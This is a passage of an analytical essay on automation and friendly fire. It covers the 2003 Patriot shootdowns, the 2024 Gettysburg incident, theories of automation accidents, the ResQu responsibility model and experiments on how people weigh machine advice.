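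There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft while searching for a missile.

US Central Command gave a different account of these minutes, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which designated it a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, then detected it and concluded that it was the target. The reports made the batteries and the centre more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. In this account people chose to fire on bad evidence, whereas in Hawley's the director misunderstood the effect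 of an order. If the radars were interfering with each other, the second report was no better as confirmation of the first than one sailor repeating another on the *Vincennes*.

### Rare errors and frequent false targets

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of major combat, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged. The crews probably hit all nine missiles, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake. That is about one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 sorties, a rate low enough to make almost anyone trust the system, but it is also 18% of the eleven targets the crews fired at.

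Both figures are right. Suppose the system wrongly engages a fraction f of N friendly flights and correctly engages all M enemy missiles. The share of its targets that are friendly is

fN / (fN + M).

In Iraq, fN was 2 and M was 9. In a hypothetical battle with 90 enemy missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, the same error rate would give 0.2 friendly targets for every 90 hostile ones, or about one in 450. With the same software, a crew that trusted it almost completely would be well calibrated in that battle but badly calibrated in Iraq. The number of flights is a crude measure, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

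The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The board also found that Mode IV had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

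A single number doesn't show what the computer is doing, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. The table places Patriot on both scales, using Hawley's description of its modes and Kahn and colleagues' comparison of it with Aegis.

| Stage | What happens in a Patriot battery | Approximate level |
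|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar finds and tracks objects, and the battery queries them by IFF | High |
| Analysing information | Software labels each track, unless the crew chooses to identify tracks by hand | High in normal use |
| Choosing an action | In semi-automatic mode, software ranks threats and a person must authorise fire | 5 |
| | In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person halts it | 6 |
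| Carrying it out | The system launches and guides the missile, which a person can abort in flight | High |

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that the F/A-18 batteries were in automatic mode, so the Tornado battery was probably the semi-automatic one. If so, requiring a person's approval (level 5) protected the Tornado no better than allowing a veto (level 6) protected the F/A-18, because in both cases the software had already mislabelled the track.

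The four stages also show what was wrong with the standby procedure. Commanders had added a human step at the last stage but left the choice of action automatic. The director thought he was only ordering a preparation, but his order removed the only obstacle to an action the system had already chosen.

Experimental evidence supports the distinction between stages. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

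In this framework, people trust a procedure, since whoever sets the mode decides in advance how far to depend on the software. Blame falls on the people who design the modes and choose between them, and for Patriot there were many. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way. Early tests suggested that the mode handled ambiguous cases too poorly for use against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. Ballistic missiles left too little time for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

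The scale, like the phrase "in the loop", leaves out how well the person can use the controls. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its setting. In 2012, another Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon to stop defining autonomy by levels.

### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why such crews struggle. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with less practice, because the machine handles the routine ones. The operator must also watch for faults, but vigilance research had found that even motivated people cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for much more than half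 an hour. If designers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than people, nobody can check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the same problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked for help after the shootdowns. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been supervising a machine notice a fault later than people who have been doing the task themselves, and they take longer to work out what is going on and resume control.

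After 1991 the Army did the opposite of what Bainbridge advised. Hawley says it cut Patriot crews' experience level and training time. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills". The Royal Air Force board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but the training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. Bainbridge wrote mainly about skills that fade, but these soldiers may never have acquired the skills.

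The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. *Machine Failing* questions whether even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information. The Tornado inquiry suggests that a short delay might have been enough, but a soldier who believes a missile is coming at him needs a strong reason to wait. Practice with false alarms might give him one. The best evidence that practice matters comes from operational tests after 2003, since tests, unlike wars, can repeat a problem with different crews. Hawley says crews in those tests still made similar mistakes when events didn't follow the script.

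In Bainbridge's argument, trust depends on an operator who has to know when to doubt the machine. On her argument, most of the blame belongs to the designers and managers who give that operator a job few people could do.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better training could remove the danger. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, classifies systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop or improvise.

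A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out surprises, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most failures. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He argued that organisations cannot easily manage such systems because surprises require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses. Extra safety devices may also make matters worse by creating new interactions.

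White's death fits this well. Commanders introduced the standby procedure as a safeguard, but it combined with automatic mode, interfering radars, an ambiguous order and an interceptor that selected its own final target. If any one of these had been absent, he would probably have landed.

The Tornado shootdown fits Perrow's theory less well because the hazard was already known. *Machine Failing* notes that testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Hawley calls both shootdowns normal accidents, yet an Army investigator told him that a paper he had drafted in 1992 predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley answers that researchers can predict the kinds of error that will occur but not their number or timing. The evidence supports this claim better than it supports Perrow's stronger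 one.

According to Perrow's theory, trusting an operator or a procedure cannot make such a system safe, and trusting a safeguard may be part of the danger. The theory assigns blame to the people higher up who decide to build and field the system. Perrow thought societies should give up a few systems altogether, including nuclear weapons.

### High reliability

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres ran complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. Authority on a carrier's flight deck is centralised during routine work but moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge when trouble starts, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these organisations share.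 People in them worry about small failures, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise over rank.

According to high-reliability theory, people should place their trust in a culture where everyone counts on colleagues to speak up and stays wary of the equipment. Leaders who let these habits decay bear most of the blame on this view, because punishing operators for honest mistakes teaches everyone to hide their errors.

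Hawley says that Patriot units did not qualify then and still did not in 2017. He says that self-congratulation after 1991 had turned into complacency, and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. *Machine Failing* accepts that crews were inexperienced but raises two objections to the theory. The researchers who developed the theory mostly studied work in which safety did not have to compete with fighting, and a careful crew cannot redesign software that a contractor specified years earlier.

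### The Army and the Navy compared

Comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis partly tests whether technical structure or culture determines accidents, because Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems' automatic functions closely match. On both, people can identify tracks by hand or leave it to software, which can either propose targets or engage them unless someone intervenes. The two services should have similar accident records if structure determines accidents, and records that differ in line with their habits if culture does.

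The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that both approaches carry risks.

The comparison shows that similar machines can be used under different doctrines. It cannot show which doctrine is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents and doesn't count the mistakes that crews caught. The jobs also differ, since short-range ballistic missiles leave Patriot crews very little time. The doctrines were also more alike than their labels suggest. Under the Navy manual, sailors who were short of time had to assume that a contact giving no correct IFF reply was an enemy, and Patriot's software also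 treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

A more recent accident weakens the contrast further. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The two airmen ejected and survived. The ship's IFF and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found a "false belief" among the crew that both were working. These sailors trusted their identification equipment too much, the error Kahn and colleagues associate with the Army.

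Both theories can explain the *Gettysburg* shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, both failures of culture. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds details that Perrow would look for. The IFF software fault affected other ships, and shortly before the cruiser fired, it had restricted its radar to let a helicopter land. High-reliability theorists have a further difficulty because carriers were their model organisations, and on the same deployment the *Truman* lost another jet when a landing cable failed, partly because of poor maintenance and insufficient training.

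### Can either theory be wrong?

Critics of Perrow, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, object that his theory is hard to falsify. It predicts that an accident will happen but not when, so a defender can attribute thirty safe years to luck. Researchers also have no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and those who look for them after a disaster will usually find both.

Perrow's defenders can reply that he did not count every disaster as a normal accident. He attributed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, for example, to neglect. His theory also predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will have more normal accidents than other systems, and that safeguards will cause some of them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan derived opposite predictions from the two theories and tested them against the records of US nuclear forces. He found more support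 for Perrow. In one case, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near a warning radar in Greenland that it was watching over as a safeguard against a surprise attack.

I think this reply succeeds for comparisons across many systems and fails for a single shootdown.

One accident cannot show, under either theory, that structure or culture was the decisive cause. A researcher can also always defend high-reliability theory after an accident by saying that the organisation had not been highly reliable. A fairer test would grade air-defence units on complexity, coupling and culture before exercises, then count the false identifications made during them, including those that crews caught.

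### Who answered for the deaths

Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew in the Tornado case and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told the British Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. Parliament could question him, but it had no power over the American crew. The British board obtained the crew's statements only because the US Army cooperated.

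In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Central Command later told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so senior officers may have overruled the board. Hawley thought the reprimand unjust because the director had done what the Army trained him to do and the board was judging him with hindsight. A reprimand would have come close to what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

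The clearest consequence was that after White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, and his view was never tested.

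## A laboratory measure of how much the human contributes

The inquiries into the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns described what the crews and the machines did, but they could not determine how much of each decision came from the people. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, try to quantify a person's causal responsibility, meaning the person's own contribution to what happens. They calculate it using ideas from signal detection theory and demonstrate the method on an imagined weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself but leaves the final decision to a person.

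### Signal detection theory

Suppose an operator has to judge whether radar contacts are hostile. Signal detection theory treats the evidence about each contact as a score. Hostile contacts tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The operator's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the operator cannot tell the groups apart.

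The operator also needs a cutoff, above which she calls a contact hostile. She scores a hit when she calls a hostile contact hostile, and a false alarm when she calls a harmless one hostile. With a cutoff halfway between the two averages, a d′ of 1 gives hits on 69% of hostile contacts and false alarms on 31% of harmless ones, and a d′ of 2.3 gives 87% and 13%. Lowering the cutoff produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, she needs better sensitivity.

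The response criterion, β, expresses the cutoff as a likelihood ratio. It is how many times likelier the evidence must be from a hostile contact than from a harmless one before she calls it hostile. The best criterion is

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_F / C_M],

where p is the probability that a contact is hostile before she looks at it, C_F is the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. This is the expected-cost rule from the *Vincennes* case, rearranged to apply to the evidence.

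A classifier's alarm changes p, so it should also change the operator's criterion. Say 40% of contacts are hostile and a miss is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Her best criterion, β*, is then 1. If a classifier with a d′ of 2.3 and the same criterion sounds an alarm, p rises to 82% and β* drops to about 1/7. She should now call the contact hostile unless her own evidence is more than seven times as likely to come from a harmless contact as from a hostile one. If the classifier sounds no alarm, p falls to 9% and β* rises to 7. An operator with a d′ of 1 who follows this rule exactly will overrule the classifier in about 1.6% of cases, because she will rarely see evidence that strong.

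Douer and Meyer treat the distance between an operator's cutoff with an alarm and her cutoff without one as a sign of trust, though strictly it measures reliance. An operator who uses the same cutoff in both cases is ignoring the machine.

### The human share

The ResQu model measures uncertainty by entropy, H. An action that people take half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss, and an action they always take has an entropy of 0. The full formula for the human share is

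Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z),

where Z is the action carried out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The top line is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the person. For a classifier that gives the operator a single label, Y, the formula reduces to H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

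Suppose the classifier sounds an alarm in half of all cases, and the operator departs from its advice 5% of the time, equally often after an alarm and after silence. She then fires in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits,

and her share is 29%. If she departed from the advice 30% of the time, it would be 88%, and at 1% it would be 8%. The share is therefore not the percentage of cases she decided. Entropy rises steeply at first, so a few departures count for a lot.

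The model also predicts what share a perfectly rational operator would have. In the weapon example, where 20% of contacts are targets, this share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when the machine is over three times as sensitive. The share is between 40% and 60% if both are equally good, and between 60% and 80% if both are equally poor, because the machine then has little to add. It rises when the person and the machine weigh costs differently. Even with a machine three times as sensitive, the share climbs from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when their criteria differ more than tenfold, because the machine's advice then reflects someone else's priorities.

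The result is the same whether the operator must approve each shot or can only veto it, because she receives the same information either way. However, the model leaves out time, which often separates the two arrangements in practice.

### Theoretical, measured and self-rated shares

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that compared these predictions with behaviour. Students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it came from a group of short ones (intact items) or long ones (defective items). A red or green light showed how an automated classifier had labelled the item. Students gained a point for a correct answer, and lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for passing a defective one. Each student did 100 trials with each of two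 classifiers, and the first 50 were for learning.

In the first experiment, 60 students worked with both a good and a poor classifier. The experimenters controlled the students' own sensitivity by changing how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped. In the second, 30 students with poor sensitivity used two good classifiers, one with a criterion that suited the students' payoffs and one with a criterion of 0.03, which caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of intact items. Afterwards the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

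| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Theoretical share | Measured share | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, matching criterion | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, criterion of 0.03 | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The averages for the six conditions follow the theory closely, with a correlation of 0.98. The model also correctly made the less obvious prediction that students would rely much less on an equally sensitive classifier whose criterion did not suit them. But a correlation only shows that the conditions come in roughly the right order and spacing. Students with poor sensitivity and a good, well-matched classifier took between three and four times the share they should have. A share of 46% corresponds to overruling the classifier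 in about 10% of cases instead of 1.6%. In the first experiment, these students did worse than they would have by copying the light.

This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability. That can't be the whole explanation, because students in the second experiment rated the matching classifier's ability at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1. They knew it was better but may not have learned from 50 practice trials how much better, or how rarely they should overrule it.

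The students' self-ratings followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six conditions. In a statistical analysis, however, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the classifier was than on their actual contribution. An operator who overrates a poor classifier might therefore underrate her own influence.

The students, mostly engineering undergraduates, could look at each rectangle for up to 30 seconds and learned straight after each answer whether they were right. Air-defence crews have neither advantage. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer have since adapted the model to account for how an organisation presents the automation's role to its users, and ran a detection experiment with 400 participants. Their *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic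 Decision Making Events* extends the model to decisions whose conditions change as they unfold. The original formula assumes that the person, the machine and the environment all behave in a stable way, an assumption that a tired crew or an enemy who changes tactics would violate.

### A share of zero in a cheese factory

The model's first use outside the laboratory was in an Israeli dairy. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an alert that tells the operator a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. If the alert is false, pressing the button to start cleaning floods the milk with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 containers produced a false alert, which made any given alert 99.975% likely to be true. The operators thought they could remember correctly nine times in ten whether a container was full.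 Even when an operator believed an alert was wrong, it was 99.8% likely to be right.

Pressing the button by mistake costs about 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to check an empty container costs 750 shekels in lost production. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for pressing the button and 748 for checking. A rational operator therefore always presses the button, so the human share is zero.

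The researchers then asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a container of milk. The control-room operator thought such a person bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief and quality manager gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal but argue that managers may blame operators for correctly trusting a reliable machine.

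The managers had a better case than one would infer from the share of zero. In the story, the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. The managers complained that the operator had not asked the supervisor. The calculation leaves out the option of phoning him, which would have cost far less than 750 shekels. The share of zero is an average over all alerts, under a fixed list of options, so it does not show that a particular operator had no reason to hesitate.

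Outsiders seem inclined to blame the human, though. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks. On average, participants rated the person's causality at 92 and the AI's at 25. They also judged the person to be more of a cause and more to blame when the AI had specified the hacking and the person only carried it out.

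### The coin-flipper and the careful observer

An operator who ignores the classifier and flips a coin has a share of 100%, because the classifier's label does not help predict what she will do. This is correct as a measure of causal influence, since the classifier had no effect on her, but absurd as a measure of merit. An operator who always does the opposite of what the label indicates has a share of zero, the same as one who always follows it.

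Even the causal reading has a problem when the operator is accurate. Suppose half of all contacts are hostile, and an operator who never looks at the classifier judges them correctly 95% of the time. The classifier is also right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to hers. They agree in 90.5% of cases because both are usually right, and her share comes out at 45%. If both were perfect, it would be zero. She is as independent of the machine as the coin-flipper, but she gets a lower score because her judgments are more accurate.

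Douer and Meyer could reply that they measure only the person's *unique* contribution, and that an observer who duplicates a good classifier adds little that the machine would not have supplied. A designer could sensibly want to know that, but a low share then doesn't prove that the person deferred to the machine. Measuring only the unique contribution also undermines their claim that the share approaches 100% as the person's sensitivity outstrips the machine's. A perfect observer working beside a classifier that is right 90% of the time, again with half the contacts hostile, would have a share of only 47%.

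The measure also weights decisions by how often they occur, regardless of what is at stake. An operator who overrules the machine once in a thousand cases has a share of about 1%, even if the target in that one case was a hospital.

### Judging a single decision

The share is an average, so it cannot show how much the human contributed to a particular strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. These measures also come closest to answering the coin-flipper objection, because they separate how much a person contributed from how reasonable the person's action was.

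In the paper's example, 20% of cases are real signals, and a classifier flags one case as a signal. The probability that the signal is real is 72% based on the classifier's output alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% based on both. The person rejects the alert, but the signal is real. The contribution measure compares the combined estimate's distance from the classifier's estimate with its distance from the person's. By this measure, the person contributed 79% of the information behind the decision.

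The second measure compares the action's expected value with that of the best available action. Here a correct answer earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. Rejecting the alert had an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it −8.4, so rejecting it gets the maximum score of 1. The person contributed most of the information, acted reasonably and was unlucky. An investigator who looked only at the outcome, or only at the 79%, might have blamed her.

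This is an improvement, but the reasonableness score depends on the units used for the payoffs. It equals e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's. An action one point worse than the best scores 37%, but if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, which changes nothing about the choice, the same action scores almost zero. The score also rates the action and not how the person reached it, so someone who picks the best action by flipping a coin gets full marks.

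To use either measure, an investigator must list what the person knew at the time. On the *Vincennes*, the air-defence adviser's console showed the airliner climbing, but he did not read it. His advice looks unreasonable if the investigator counts the altitude as information he had, and much better if not. The investigator cannot use the formula to decide whether he should have looked, because that depends on the duties of his post.

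*AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing systems of several AI agents, starts from a different idea of causation, defined by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action made the difference. If two commands were each enough to cause a harm, each sender's degree is one half. The degrees need not add up to one, and a missing order to halt also counts as a possible cause. An officer whose approval was necessary for a strike has a degree of 1 even if she approves everything, in which case her ResQu share would be zero. *AUDITA* partly reconciles the two results by separately marking anyone who only passed on what they received.

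Douer and Meyer found the Chockler–Halpern measure of limited use for designing systems because it needs a known outcome and ignores probabilities. In an inquiry after a strike, however, the investigators know the outcome.

### Rules that require a person's approval

Douer and Meyer mainly criticise the rule that a person must approve each use of force. They borrow an example from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which an operator sits in a closed room and presses a button to authorise a weapon to fire whenever a light comes on. A human is in the loop, but she knows only that the light is on, and by Douer and Meyer's measure her contribution is zero. They see the same risk in the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company can comply by employing someone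 to approve what the software recommends.

They conclude that as machines improve, designers and regulators will have to choose between letting them act with little human involvement and accepting worse performance to preserve a human role. They recommend neither option. Keeping a person who approves decisions in name only avoids the choice and leaves someone to take the blame. The model cannot fill a responsibility gap, because it measures the operator's contribution but does not determine whether the designer who set the classifier's criterion or the commander who fielded it should answer for the rest.

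The argument that approval alone guarantees very little holds up, even though the measure has flaws. But replacing the approval rule with a minimum human share would be a mistake. In the first experiment, swapping the good classifier for the poor one raised the theoretical share of a student with poor sensitivity from 12% to 69%. An army could likewise meet the minimum by buying worse software, or by encouraging its operators to overrule the machine at random.

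A more useful rule would require conditions that let an approver contribute, such as a source of information independent of the classifier, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. Armed forces could test such a rule by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how often operators reject them and how often they reject correct ones. A commander needs to know these two counts separately, but the ResQu share combines them into one number.

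## The aircraft identification experiments: when people follow a machine's advice

The students in Douer and Meyer's study answered each question once, with the classifier's light in view, so the researchers couldn't tell from any single answer whether the light had influenced it. Psychologists who study advice often ask for an answer both before and after giving the advice. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Lauren Kahn used this design in two experiments on identifying military aircraft. The first tested members of the general public, and the second, run with Laura Resnick Samotin, tested future US Army officers.

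### The judge-advisor framework

In the judge-advisor framework, a person (the judge) gives a first answer, receives a recommendation and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice,

w = (B − A) / (R − A),

where A is the first answer, R the recommendation and B the final answer. Suppose an operator estimates that an aircraft is 40 kilometres away, the software says 60, and the operator settles on 50. The weight is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the operator had ignored the software and 1 if the operator had adopted its figure.

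*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies typically find an average weight on advice of about 0.3, so people favour their own judgement. That average could mean that people always move 30% of the way towards the advice, or that they ignore it seven times in ten and adopt it the other three.

To find out which, Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display. Each person did this 105 times and could revise each estimate. On most trials, people saw a recommendation before giving their second answer, and they always saw the true figure afterwards. The recommendations were accurate at first, then poor, then accurate again. When two estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the advice is V_A / (V_A + V_R), where V_A is the variance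 of the person's own errors and V_R is the variance of the adviser's. The last column of the table applies this rule, assuming that people's errors followed a bell curve.

| Phase | Average error of first answer | Average error of advice | Weight given | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.1 points | 0.75 points | 0.57 | about 0.95 |
| Poor advice | 2.9 points | 5 points | 0.32 | about 0.3 |
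| Accurate again | 2.8 points | 0.75 points | 0.46 | about 0.95 |

People gave the poor advice roughly the weight it deserved and the good advice far too little. They also lost trust faster than they regained it, even though the advice in the last phase was as good as in the first. But they did not lose it at once. They still gave the first poor recommendation a weight of 0.50, before they could know that the quality had dropped, compared with 0.59 for the one just before it.

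Most people who behaved consistently were averaging. A model in which people always move the same fraction of the way toward the advice was the best fit for 36 of the 89 participants in both accurate phases, and for 77 in at least one. Only four consistently gave extra weight to surprising advice, and nobody consistently gave it less. The experimenters never told participants that the recommendations came from a machine, and assumed they would work this out from the regular timing of the recommendations.

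When the only answers are "friendly" and "enemy", people can't average their own answer with the adviser's. The weight they give the advice can only be 0 or 1, and researchers can observe it only when the adviser disagrees, so they count how often people switch. This count misses advice that changes a person's confidence but not their answer. For example, an operator who is 80% sure that an aircraft is friendly may become only 55% sure when the software identifies it as an enemy. She still answers "friendly" and is counted as uninfluenced, although on a real ship she might now ask for a second look.

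### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They predicted that people with no background in AI would avoid its advice, those with some background would rely on it too much, and those with a strong background would rely on it about as much as they should.

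The sample was 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten timed trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each image and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five harder trials, one of the three features was completely hidden.

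After each first answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification. The experimenters randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them, and whether its identification was right. The participant then saw a reminder of the first answer and could keep or change it. In one trial in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

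People changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. Most of the influences on switching were small:

- Extensive testing raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human analyst.
- The harder trials raised it by 3.5 points for the AI and 4.1 for the human.
- People who got every practice image wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, and people with perfect scores after 18%.

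People whose general trust in AI was below the median mostly disregarded the information about testing, while those above the median switched more often when the AI was well tested.

### The knowledge curve

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's familiarity with AI, experience using it and score on two quiz questions into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. With other characteristics held at their averages, the probability of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25% for people with more AI background, and fell to 16% for those at the top.

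The rise and fall match the prediction, but there is little evidence for the curve's shape near and beyond its peak. The published coefficients for the index and its square are 1.289 and −1.547, which put the peak at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, so most people were on the rising part. The curve falls to 16% only at an index of 1, which nobody scored. At the highest score, around 0.9, it gives about 19%, almost the same as at the lowest score.

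Horowitz and Kahn call the people at the bottom averse and the people at the top appropriately reliant, yet both groups switched about equally often. A switching rate cannot separate the two groups because it combines a general readiness to switch with the ability to tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory measures these separately.

The better evidence comes from the trials in which switching changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI used the advice better, but it doesn't show that AI knowledge was the cause, since people who do well on an AI quiz may also look more carefully at aircraft.

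### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, recruited from an international relations course that every cadet takes. Their two competing predictions were that officers might rely on AI too much because modern war rewards speed, and that officers' training might teach them to use it with care. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

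| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in easier trials, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| General trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the civilians did, but relied on it less. One survey question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, helps explain this. Among cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by 7 percentage points, while among civilians, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 points. That belief is more relevant to accepting an AI's identification than the rest of the trust scale, which covers, for example, whether AI is exciting or sinister.

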